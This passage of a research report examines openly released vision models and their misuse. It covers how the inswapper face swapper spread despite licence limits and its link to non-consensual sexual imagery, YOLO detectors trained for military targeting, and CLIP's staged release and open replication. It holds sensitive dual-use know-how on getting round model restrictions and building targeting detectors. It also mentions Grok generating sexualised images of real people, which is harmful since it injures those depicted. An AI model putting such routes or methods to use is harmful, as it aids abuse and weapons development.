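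RunDiffusion, which rents out computers with image-generation software installed, stopped hosting inswapper because of its licence. Its customers could still swap faces, because the company also published a guide showing them how to upload the file themselves. This took them a few extra minutes and made them, rather than RunDiffusion, responsible for complying with the licence.

Other copies remained, and their labels were unreliable. Dullson tagged *innswap* with the MIT licence, directly above a sentence limiting it to non-commercial research. Thram (2023) uploaded *inswapper_128* under an open-source licence that permits commercial use and described it as a mirror of the model "used for roop". *FaceFusion Mobile model sets* did keep the non-commercial label on versions of inswapper and ArcFace converted for Android phones, and credited FaceFusion with distributing the original files. Converting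 a model changes its hash, so a platform searching for exact copies by hash would miss the phone versions.

Some of the programs' developers added their own requests. In *sd-webui-roop*, an extension that adds Roop to a popular Stable Diffusion interface, s0md3v advises users to get consent from real people and to say that the result is a deepfake. Like OpenFace's appeal to privacy, this advice depends on users' goodwill.

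The developers had more success controlling the use of models they never released. Dullson complained that the newer, sharper version of inswapper was "gated behind a discord bot". According to *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing*, InsightFace now offers two private models, Dax and Evi, only through its servers, and promises to review how each customer intends to use them. On the same page, InsightFace calls the older inswapper model the "de facto standard" for open-source face swapping, sells commercial licences for it and shows programmers how to download it, so a person who fails the review for Evi can still run inswapper on their own computer.

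Home users can also make up much of the difference in quality. CountFloyd's upload included GFPGAN, another released model that sharpens faces, so roop-unleashed can enlarge inswapper's small output. FaceFusion's collection has another swapper, hyperswap_1a_256, whose name indicates a face 256 pixels wide, with four times as many pixels as inswapper's. An independent developer has published code that aims to reproduce inswapper from scratch. The restriction may have encouraged some of this work.

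### Use for non-consensual sexual images

Researchers have measured the trade in fake sexual images of real people mostly by counting programs, files and victims, which doesn't show how many images came from inswapper. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 "nudifying" programs built on openly available models, such as DeepFaceLab, DeepNude and FaceSwap. DeepFaceLab, on GitHub since 2018, was the most popular. Its developers also built MrDeepFakes, a site for fake sexual videos that had drawn more than a billion views by 2023. FaceSwap's developers say they have zero tolerance for sexual content, but nothing in the software prevents it.

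Many of the victims are not famous. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), an analysis of the law on AI-generated sexual images, cites a study of 4chan, an anonymous forum, in which 55.8 per cent of the people targeted were not celebrities. Earlier studies put that share at 4.7 per cent. The samples may differ too much for an exact comparison, but the large gap suggests that abusers have moved towards targeting people they know.

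That shift makes it important how many photographs a tool needs. An abuser can find thousands of pictures of a film star, but perhaps only one or two of a colleague. DeepFaceLab suits targets with many available pictures, while a tool such as Roop, built on inswapper, also works with a single one. One-photograph swapping therefore probably widened the range of possible victims when it became easy to use in 2023. The forum study does not test this, and by then other tools could also produce a sexual image from a single photograph.

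More recent evidence suggests a move away from face swapping. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 submissions on Reddit from June to November 2025. 4chan users shared 156 adapters that make image generators depict particular people, covering 141 female celebrities. Training an adapter can take as few as 20 pictures. On Reddit, the study found links to 54 commercial nudifying services. The study's list of resources has a category for image generators but none for face swappers, so the study cannot show that inswapper had fallen out of use. A commercial service could also run inswapper on its own servers without customers or researchers knowing.

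*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same change over a longer period. In December 2017, Reddit users made fake nude pictures of celebrities with a face-swap model. Over the next eight years, people adapted the open-weight image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of variants for this purpose. Then users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised images with Grok, which xAI hosts on its own servers. Grok shows that moving a model such as inswapper from open release to hosting does not prevent abuse unless the host also refuses harmful requests.

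InsightFace lists the non-consensual use of people's likenesses among the risks of face swapping. The use of inswapper in general-purpose swapping tools is well documented, but none of this evidence links it to a particular abusive image or nudifying service, so the model does not reach step 3 for that use. The lack of a link may reflect what researchers have counted more than what people have done, since people who make such images have no reason to record which model they used.

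Substitutes existed before inswapper and have multiplied since. *DeepfakeGenome* (2026), a study of how to trace deepfakes to their source, cites FSGAN, a 2019 method that needs no training for each new person, and SimSwap, from 2020. It also still cites inswapper, but credits it to Roop rather than InsightFace. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a test set for deepfake detectors, refers readers to someone else's copy of inswapper. These are only citations, at step 1, but they show that the model has become associated with people other than its developers, who tried to move its users elsewhere.

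*ALADDIN* (2026), a newer face swapper, is being released more cautiously. Its developers, who work on identity checks, first published a detector for its images. They have also released the code, but plan to give the weights only to approved researchers, under terms that forbid impersonation, fraud and non-consensual content. They justify building the model partly by noting that public tools already make convincing swaps, so the people who test identity checks need equally strong examples. Applicants they turn down can use those public tools too, but restricting the weights can still deny them ALADDIN's main advantage, speed. The model swaps a face in one step, which the developers acknowledge makes large-scale abuse cheaper.

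## YOLO object detectors and military targeting

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of object detectors that find people, vehicles and other objects in video and are fast enough to run on a small drone. Joseph Redmon, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, created the first version with three colleagues in 2015 and let anyone use it for anything. In 2020 he gave up computer vision research because of its military uses and effects on privacy. Other groups continued the series, and researchers in China and Ukraine have trained later versions to recognise military targets, but evidence that a particular weapon runs YOLO is much harder to find.

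### How YOLO finds objects in one pass

Many earlier detectors first picked out regions of a picture that might contain an object, often about 2,000 of them, and then classified each region. YOLO produces all the boxes and labels in a single pass through the network.

The original version scales a picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. The network learns to detect each object from the cell that contains the object's centre. For every cell, it outputs two candidate boxes and 20 class probabilities, one for each kind of object in the training data. Each box has five numbers: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for the confidence that the box contains an object and fits it well. Each cell therefore yields 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers, and the whole picture yields 1,470.

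The program scores each box by multiplying the box's confidence by its cell's class probabilities. If a box has a confidence of 0.9 and the probability of "car" in its cell is 0.8, the box scores 0.72 as a car. The program drops every box whose best score is below a threshold the user chooses. YOLOv8, a version from 2023, works on the same principle but uses three grids, the finest with 80 by 80 cells, which helps it find small objects. It predicts one box per cell, 8,400 in all, and scores the classes without a separate confidence number.

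Neighbouring cells often produce boxes around the same object. To remove the duplicates, most versions of YOLO keep the box with the highest score, delete any box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeat with the highest-scoring box left. They measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, the program might delete any box labelled "lorry" whose IoU with the highest-scoring "lorry" box is above 0.5.

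| Box | Top left corner | Bottom right corner | Score | IoU with box A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100 | 300, 200 | 0.90 | – | Kept |
| B | 120, 110 | 320, 210 | 0.75 | 0.68 | Deleted |
| C | 290, 100 | 490, 200 | 0.80 | 0.03 | Kept |

Each box covers 20,000 pixels. A and B share 180 × 90 = 16,200 of them, so their IoU is 16,200 / (40,000 − 16,200) = 0.68, and the program treats B as a second box around the first lorry. C barely touches A, so the program counts it as another lorry. The rule can also delete a correct box when one vehicle stands partly behind another, which is one reason detectors do worse on crowded scenes.

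Redmon's team reported that YOLO processed 45 pictures a second on a desktop graphics card. At that rate, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel less than half a metre between pictures, compared with 20 metres if the detector needed a full second for each one. The smallest YOLOv8 network has only about 3 million weights, roughly an eighth as many as ResNet-50. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) say YOLO suits small drones because it combines speed and accuracy with modest memory use. Newer designs based on transformers beat it by at least 17 per cent on a standard test, but they are harder to train, and their developers have not optimised them for the limited computers on small drones.

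### From Redmon's open code to Ultralytics

Redmon published YOLO with Darknet, his own software for running neural networks. Darknet's licence declared the software public domain and allowed any use. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research had partly funded the work, as Barker (2021) notes in *Giving Precision Munitions ‘Eyes’ and a ‘Brain’*. Redmon's 2018 paper on the third version, YOLOv3, disclosed this funding and included a sarcastic remark about the military's record with new technology.

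In February 2020 Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing vision research because the military applications and privacy concerns had become impossible to ignore. He left the code online, and removing it would have made little difference because so many copies were in circulation. In April Alexey Bochkovskiy, who maintained a popular copy of Darknet, published YOLOv4 with two researchers in Taiwan. In June the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5. Redmon had not published a new version since 2018, so his departure may not have slowed the series. It publicised his objection and may have influenced what other researchers chose to work on, but counting YOLO's users could not show whether it had that influence.

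Ultralytics has since released YOLOv8 and several later versions under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL-3.0). YOLOv5 first had a similar licence, but Ultralytics later moved it to AGPL-3.0 too. Anyone who distributes software containing the code, or runs a modified version as an online service, must offer the recipients or users the complete source code under the same terms. Companies that don't want to share their code can buy a commercial licence from Ultralytics.

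The AGPL limits what can be kept secret from users, but not what the software is used for. An army that fine-tunes YOLOv8 and installs it on its own drones doesn't have to share the source code, because it has distributed nothing outside the organisation. A contractor that sells the army a drone with YOLOv8 inside must offer the code to the army, but not to the public. Both can comply with the licence and still keep a targeting system secret. Like InsightFace's terms for ArcFace, the licence mainly determines who has to pay.

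### Chinese research on military targets

Barker, then a research intern at the US National Defense University, reviewed 16 Chinese papers on recognising military targets, written by authors from the People's Liberation Army, universities and industry. YOLO and SSD300, another one-pass detector, had become common in this literature over the previous two years. Many of the authors wrote that they wanted to help develop precision munitions that could recognise their own targets, and some also wanted to speed up the analysis of satellite and reconnaissance images.

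In the researchers' own tests, these detectors found military objects with more than 80 per cent accuracy, though they did worse on small or tightly clustered targets. One group reported about 92 per cent accuracy in picking out US military aircraft from civilian ones parked on runways. A 2020 dissertation also ranked the objects in a picture by threat, based on their type, distance, mobility and ability to attack. The percentages come from different pictures and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The researchers warned that combat would be harder than their tests.

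Sixteen papers, chosen partly by citation count, cannot show how common YOLO is in Chinese military research. They are stronger evidence than a patent citation, because several authors trained a detector and reported the results. That puts YOLO at step 2 of the evidence scale, where someone has made a derivative. Several of the papers are master's theses, and a thesis project is far from a guidance system installed on a missile.

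In *Toward Optical Military Targets*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of aerial pictures with five classes: tank, battleship, fighter, chopper and soldier. The team includes members from the Harbin Institute of Technology and an aerospace institute in Xi'an. They started from YOLOv7, changed how it combines visual features, and then pruned it, deleting parts of the network that contribute little to the result. They report that the smaller network performed as well as before on their dataset, and propose it for reconnaissance drones, where it would run faster and draw less power. Again, the paper contains no record of anyone deploying the network.

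The Chinese authors complained more about the shortage of pictures than about the detectors. A student who trained YOLOv3 for a master's thesis found that a military database had too few images and too few types of target, and so added pictures from public sources and labelled them by hand. Analysts at the PLA's Naval Research Academy also said the quality of the samples was a problem. YOLO learns from pictures in which a person has already drawn and named the boxes, so Barker's suggestion that deep learning could avoid much of the labelling does not apply to it.

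### The Zhousidun dataset of warships

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a dataset of 608 labelled warship pictures on Roboflow, a site for sharing images and training models. Its title, *Zhousidun*, means "Zeus's Shield" and is the Chinese name for Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system. Most of the pictures show American destroyers of the Arleigh Burke class. Others show ships from Japan, South Korea, Australia, Spain and Norway, and three show Chinese ships.

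The Zhousidun boxes are unusual because they mark the radars on a ship's superstructure and the missile launchers towards its bow and stern. Gupta and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on detecting ships and found that almost all modern methods draw one box around the whole vessel. A model trained on the Zhousidun boxes could help a weapon aim at the radars and launchers. It could also help to tell destroyers from other ships, since few other vessels have the same equipment.

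An account whose name suggests a link to ShanghaiTech University uploaded the dataset, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that it published the pictures by accident. They could not establish what the dataset was for. Its maker might have been a university researcher testing new tools, a navy computer scientist, or an undergraduate hoping to impress a defence employer. Any of them could have assembled it, because the pictures came from news sites, military publicity and Google Earth screenshots.

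The Berkeley team wanted to know how good a targeting model someone could build from these files. They trained the large version of YOLOv8 on 557 of the images and kept the other 51 for testing. They guessed that the PLA would use YOLOv8 because they thought no state was likely to have better detectors than the public ones. Roboflow had squeezed every image to 640 by 640 pixels, so in a photograph of the USS Paul Hamilton that was originally 2,274 by 1,494 pixels, the ship looks about a third too short for its height. Training ran for 200 passes through the images on ten graphics cards, and the results stopped improving after about 150.

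Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. The team counted a box as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box was at least 0.5. Lowering the score threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so researchers combine the results at all thresholds into one number, average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this number over all classes.

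The model reached an mAP of 0.926 on the 51 test images. Those images came from the same kinds of sources as the training images, so the team also built a 3D computer model of the USS Arleigh Burke in a moderate sea. They rendered it from positions all around and above the ship to imitate views from a small drone and a satellite, and used these renders only for testing.

| Test images | mAP | Recall | Precision |
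|---|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun's own test images | 0.926 | – | – |
| Synthetic ship, all angles | 0.411 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic ship, oblique angles | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic ship, satellite angles | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Out of 100 radars and launchers seen from oblique angles, the model would find about 33 and draw about five false boxes. From satellite angles, it would find 20 and draw about 91 false boxes, which would make it useless for choosing a target. The mAP for all angles is higher than the recall because mAP also includes results at lower confidence thresholds, where the model finds more of the equipment but raises more false alarms.

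The first score is probably a little too high, because the team reports the highest mAP from the whole training run. If they picked that point in training by its result on the 51 images, the test was not fully independent. The drop to 0.411 has more than one possible cause, since the second test changed both the source of the pictures and the viewing angles. A network trained on photographs may do worse on computer graphics even when the angle is familiar. However, this cannot easily explain the difference between 0.51 and 0.18, because both scores come from renderings of the same ship. The more likely reason is that the dataset's satellite pictures were poor.

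The weights were identical in all four tests, so the gap shows how much a detector's usefulness depends on its training pictures. Anyone can download YOLOv8, but few people have good pictures of destroyers taken from the angle of a drone or satellite. Restricting the detector would therefore have withheld the part that was easiest to replace. Gupta and colleagues name three other free toolkits for building detectors, including the Chinese PaddleDetection. Released weights still matter, because a designer without a pretrained network would need far more than 557 pictures.

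Gupta and colleagues conclude that no military is likely to field this model as it stands. They expect that a small set of real pictures, together with modern pretraining and fine-tuning, could turn it into a powerful detector. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their scores also apply to single images, and a model can be more useful on video than its recall suggests, because a drone records many frames of the same ship. If the model had an independent one-in-three chance of detecting a radar in each frame, it would detect the radar at least once in ten frames about 98 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because successive frames look alike and tend to produce the same mistakes.

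The documented YOLO model trained on Zhousidun is the Berkeley team's own, and the team put its code and weights on GitHub. The study does not show that the PLA or anyone else in China trained YOLO on the dataset. The published files can help a navy test how visible its ships are or give an opponent a starting point.

Barker reached a similar view of pictures and software two years before the dataset came to light. He argued against restricting open-source code and saw a growing case for controlling exports of military imagery instead. Zhousidun supports his position on code better than his position on imagery. Pictures are scarcer than software, but the Berkeley team traced most of the oblique ones to media and military outlets. Export controls on commercial satellite images would not have kept those pictures out of the dataset, because navies would also have had to stop publishing photographs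 of their own ships.

### YOLO in Ukrainian drone software

DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on open-source software such as YOLOv8. The trade publication makes this claim in a single sentence and gives no count of systems. The claim is consistent with interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The report found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on existing open-source vision models because they are quick to adapt and cost little, which matters most for drones that fly only once.

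Root-Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes Voron, a detector for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which send live video to a pilot. Oleksandr Shynkarenko developed it with almost no experience of machine learning. He spent two weeks labelling frames of drone footage, then trained two versions of YOLOv8 in 48 hours on a free Google service. He trained the better one on 13,890 images in just over seven hours, and it reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.794.

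The article describes that score as correctly identifying about 80 per cent of objects, but mAP combines precision and recall and is not a percentage of objects found. Shynkarenko supplied the account himself, and Root-Nation takes no responsibility for its accuracy. He had tested Voron only on recorded video and had not connected it to a drone, so the project reaches step 2. Even so, the project shows that a person now needs little money or training to make a military derivative of YOLO.

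Shynkarenko intends Voron to recognise only military targets, but it cannot do that with its five classes, because one is "person" and another covers both civilian and military vehicles. DroneXL quotes an assessment that nobody has solved the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. A detector can only distinguish categories that are labelled separately, and a photograph taken from several hundred metres away may show nothing to base those labels on.

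He also plans to share the model only with Ukrainian military organisations, under non-disclosure agreements. Ultralytics says the AGPL covers models trained with its software. The AGPL permits use in weapons, but it does not let a distributor add restrictions of that kind on sharing. If Ultralytics is right, he would need a commercial licence to distribute the model this way.

An "AI drone" does not necessarily contain an object detector like YOLO. The Kyiv Independent reports that AI on Ukrainian FPV drones is mostly used for last-mile targeting. The pilot selects something on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the connection. Software can do this by following a patch of the image from frame to frame, without identifying what the patch shows. CSIS reports that such guidance raises the share of strikes that reach their target from about 10–20 per cent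 to about 70–80 per cent. Those figures come largely from people who make or use the systems, but they explain why simple trackers were in demand before anyone trusted a drone to choose its own targets.

Some Ukrainian products do recognise objects. ZIR, a module about the size of a bar of soap, detects infantry, civilian cars, lorries, artillery and tanks, and can lock on to them from a kilometre away. Its makers trained it on public data. CSIS does not name the neural network ZIR uses, so it may not be YOLO.

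Ukraine's defence ministry manages its data largely in line with the lessons of the Zhousidun results. Its Avengers team built a large collection of battlefield footage, labelled under consistent rules. Approved companies can train models on selected parts of it inside the ministry's system, without removing the footage. The team also found that several small models, each for one type of camera or drone, were more accurate than a single large one. Ukrainian developers encrypt the finished software so that Russian engineers cannot copy it from a crashed drone. The encryption also prevents outsiders from finding out which released model the software came from.

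### Russian drones that choose their own targets

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. It described a Russian drone that processed video on a Jetson module. The drones flew in test groups of two to six, with wings of different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another, and Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day. But *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* has since reported Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, as saying that Russia now routinely uses the V2U and new versions of the Molniya drone that can operate autonomously. He reportedly said that Ukraine has comparable prototypes but has not managed to mass-produce them.

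Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin in the V2U, a strike drone. The agency first noticed the drone at an event in Kazan in September 2024, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The Long War Journal could not establish who makes it. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in mid-2025 still had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication, so an operator could not have picked their targets during flight.

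This history comes from CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which also contains the most specific public claim linking a released vision model to a weapon, that the V2U "reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5 neural network". The link would reach step 4, the highest on the scale, if an examiner read that name from the storage of a recovered drone, but "reportedly" doesn't specify who identified the network or how.

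The rest of the CSIS description is another reason for caution, because it doesn't match how YOLOv5 works. CSIS writes that the network recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion, not by semantic classification (sorting objects into named categories). YOLOv5 assigns every box to a named category, and it examines one frame at a time, so it cannot detect motion. Other software on the drone might track movement between frames, or the description might mix up two systems. YOLOv5 would be an unsurprising choice for a Jetson Orin, which is fast enough to run it on live video, but that doesn't show that the V2U uses it. Until someone publishes the file or an examiner's report, the reported link between the V2U and YOLO is credible but unconfirmed.

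The Molniya began as a roughly $300 drone made of foam and plywood, which volunteers designed in garages. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the later Molniya-2 in September 2025. CSIS describes the Molniya's early guidance as a simple tracker that locked on to a moving, high-contrast shape that an operator had selected. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates the Molniya's first AI-guided test flights to May 2026. On 3 July, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported large numbers of these drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia.

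Three days later, a Molniya killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The *New York Times* investigated the strike with Ukrainian officers and specialists who had examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings. Operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, but its software chose the exact target in the last part of the flight. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get past a building and exploded beside it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

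The drone was one of about six, and Ukrainian air defence officers detected no radio signals from any of them. The specialists had also recovered modules from other drones, including intact ones from test flights. The modules were unencrypted and contained pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and code listing the categories of object the drone could recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin.

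The Insider does not name the detector, and a list of categories cannot identify it, because every detector that labels objects needs such a list. The investigators may know more than they have made public. Model files exported with Ultralytics' software normally contain the company's name and the software version next to the class names, although a developer can remove the name and version. For now, the Molniya is at step 4 for the Jetson module, but its link to YOLO is unproven.

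A ban on exporting YOLO models would presumably be even easier to evade than restrictions on the Jetson, a physical product that costs several hundred dollars. Nvidia says that it does not sell the modules in Russia, but the one in the new Russian cruise missile was made in March 2025, after Western governments had imposed broad export restrictions. Nvidia says that resellers offer the modules widely and that it cannot track each one. A YOLO file can be as small as a few megabytes and needs no reseller.

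### Clearing explosives and stopping drones

Researchers have trained YOLO detectors to find landmines and unexploded shells in drone photographs. An aerial survey can show deminers where to start without anyone having to cross the field. Others have used YOLO on drones to locate drop points for supplies after disasters. In their review of ship detection, Gupta and colleagues write that similar methods can help monitor illegal fishing, sanctions evasion and damage to coral reefs.

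A detector can need less accuracy to be useful in an attack than to be safe for humanitarian work. If a model finds 90 per cent of the 50 unexploded shells in a field, five remain, and a farmer who trusts the result may step on one. The model can help to set priorities, but people still have to check the ground. An attack drone only has to find one target. A recall of 0.33 would be disastrous for a deminer, but might satisfy an attacker who has many drones and doesn't much care what the false detections turn out to be.

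Open detectors also help people under attack. In *Object Detection Models in Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Zaritskyi, of Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv, tested small detectors other than YOLO for interceptor drones, which hunt other drones and have little onboard computing power. This work is at an early stage. The Kyiv Independent quotes a view that most Ukrainian interceptors still lack the AI in Merops, a system made by a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

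Barker and the Berkeley team also argue that knowing an opponent's software helps defenders prepare for it. Barker suggests looking for weaknesses in the algorithms, tampering with data that the PLA might train on, and practising against the same detectors in exercises. A navy could, for example, test camouflage on the Berkeley model. A technique that works against one fine-tuned network often works partly against another from the same family, but not reliably, and the defender has to guess the right family. Ukraine encrypts its own software, which suggests that people who build these systems see some danger in letting an enemy study them.

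A licence that banned military use would have affected these groups unequally. A Ukrainian company that hopes to sell to Western governments has a reason to respect a licence, and a developer of demining software might be unsure whether it allowed work with an army's engineers. Russian developers who already obtain embargoed chips through resellers have much less to fear from breaching one. The strongest argument for such a ban is that it would have kept Ultralytics from supplying weapons makers with polished, well-documented software and regular updates. But those weapons makers could have used the other free toolkits or Redmon's original code, which permits the uses he later objected to.

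## CLIP: a staged release and its open replication

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, measures how well each picture fits a description that the user types, such as "a photo of a dog". A YOLO detector, by contrast, finds only the categories that its developer has labelled. OpenAI released CLIP's weights in stages over 15 months, did not release the training data, and said that surveillance and face recognition were outside the model's scope. Before the last stage, volunteers had begun to build a public equivalent, using CLIP to select the training pictures.

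### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of values. Scaling each embedding to length 1, multiplying the two value by value, and adding up the results gives their cosine similarity. As in ArcFace's training, a higher value means a closer match.

OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the training task: given a picture, predict which of 32,768 captions accompanied it on the web. Comparing 32,768 pictures with as many captions produces about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. The similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between picture *i* and caption *j* becomes a probability:

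*P*(caption *j* | picture *i*) = exp(100 *s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100 *s*ᵢₖ)

Training raises this probability for each picture's true caption, and the corresponding probability for each caption's true picture. To choose the right caption for a picture of a husky in the snow, the networks have to distinguish dogs from wolves and snow from sand, although nobody has labelled either. Training also adjusts the multiplier, which is 100 in the released models.

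A user can sort pictures into new categories by writing one caption for each category. OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository has an example with a picture of a diagram and three captions. OpenAI prints only the final percentages, so the similarities below are made-up values that reproduce those percentages.

| Caption | Similarity | Times 100 | Exponential, relative to the top caption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
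| "a diagram" | 0.255 | 25.5 | 1 | 99.3% |
| "a dog" | 0.200 | 20.0 | e^−5.5 ≈ 0.0041 | 0.4% |
| "a cat" | 0.197 | 19.7 | e^−5.8 ≈ 0.0030 | 0.3% |

The probabilities compare only the captions the user supplies. If the user deleted "a diagram", the same similarities would give "a dog" 57 per cent, even though the picture contains no dog. OpenAI found a more harmful example when it tested CLIP with a list of labels that included race categories and words such as "criminal" and "animal". The model classified about 32.3 per cent of pictures of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding the label "child" reduced the share to 8.7 per cent.

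The caption embeddings serve the same function as ResNet-50's last layer, the table *W*. An engineer who wants to classify ten types of vehicle can type ten phrases instead of collecting a few thousand pictures. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. OpenAI's best version matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled photographs. But CLIP was barely better than chance at counting objects and read only 88 per cent of handwritten digits correctly.

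### Five releases and a model card

OpenAI had trained the large models by the time of the announcement, but released the small ones first. In the names below, "RN" stands for ResNet and "ViT" for vision transformer, a newer network design. The letter after "ViT" gives the size, with B for base and L for large.

| Released | Models | Weights, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50, ViT-B/32 | 102, 151 |
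| March 2021 | RN101, RN50x4 | 120, 178 |
| July 2021 | RN50x16, ViT-B/16 | 291, 150 |
| January 2022 | RN50x64, ViT-L/14 | 623, 428 |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14 for larger pictures | 428 |

The main result, matching ResNet-50, came from the model in the last row, so outsiders waited 15 months for its weights. Until then they had ViT-B/32, which classified about 63 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, and later ViT-B/16, at 69 per cent.

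OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. It had collected about 400 million pairs of images and text by searching for roughly 500,000 terms and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications use public data instead.

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP named AI researchers as the main intended users and listed any deployed use, commercial or not, as "currently out of scope". Even image search in a restricted setting needed thorough testing first, because CLIP's accuracy varied widely with the choice of categories. Surveillance and face recognition were always out of scope "regardless of performance of the model", because the field lacked testing norms and checks to ensure fair use.

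The code's MIT licence contains none of these limits. Qualcomm's *OpenAI-Clip* page offers ViT-B/16 for its chips under that licence and suggests using it for image search and content moderation. Roboflow, which sells vision tools, tells customers they don't need a commercial licence to deploy CLIP. The model card, like OpenFace's appeal to privacy, doesn't bind either company. Hugging Face counted about 6.4 million downloads of ViT-L/14 in one month. Even allowing for automated requests, the model has a much wider audience than the one OpenAI described.

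### OpenAI's tests on security cameras and celebrities

OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on still images from outdoor security cameras. CLIP chose the right caption for the main subject of a scene, such as an empty car park or a school campus, from several options 91.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a caption that was nearly right, for example one with the wrong colour of car, accuracy fell to 51.1 per cent, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7 per cent of the time. It did little better than guessing at detecting whether a small detail was present, such as a person standing in a corner.

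OpenAI's researchers also gave CLIP photographs of celebrities and a list of names. It chose the right name 59.2 per cent of the time from 100 candidates and 43.3 per cent from 1,000, where random guessing would score 1 and 0.1 per cent. Commercial face recognition was much better, but nobody had trained CLIP to recognise faces, and it had learned these names from captions on the web. *Evaluating CLIP*, a follow-up from August 2021, concluded more broadly that such models could serve niche purposes for which no specialised model or dataset existed.

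*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) turned this ability into a privacy test. If a model can pick the right name for a person's photographs from a long list, its training data probably included that person. People have few other ways to find out, because OpenAI withheld the data.

### How LAION and OpenCLIP caught up

LAION, a German non-profit organisation run largely by volunteers, set out to replace the missing data. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) collected pictures and their alt text, the descriptions that web authors add for people who can't see the picture, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed duplicates, tiny files and very short texts. Then they ran each remaining pair through CLIP and dropped those with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples.

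The result was about 400 million pairs, as many as OpenAI had used. LAION published links to the images and software that could download 100 million of them in 20 hours on one computer. At that rate, downloading the whole set would take three and a half days, given enough storage.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) records that LAION released LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs, at the end of March 2022. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) puts the collection at 50 billion pairs before the CLIP filter, so the filter removed nearly nine in ten. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, long after others had trained models on the original.

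OpenCLIP, an open-source project that began in 2021, wrote the training software and ran it on LAION's data. According to Mintlify's copy of the project's documentation, an early ViT-B/32 matched OpenAI's after about 36 hours of training on 128 GPUs. The larger models took longer to train. *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) announced three of them, and *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) announced a fourth.

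| Date | OpenCLIP model | Accuracy on ImageNet | OpenAI's model of the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2022 | ViT-B/32 | 65.6% | About 63% |
| 15 September 2022 | ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| 15 September 2022 | ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | None |
| 24 January 2023 | ViT-G/14 | 80.1% | None |

The replication was further along in search than its ImageNet accuracy suggests. Beaumont reports that, on a standard set of photographs, OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 placed the right photograph among the first five results for a written description 71.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

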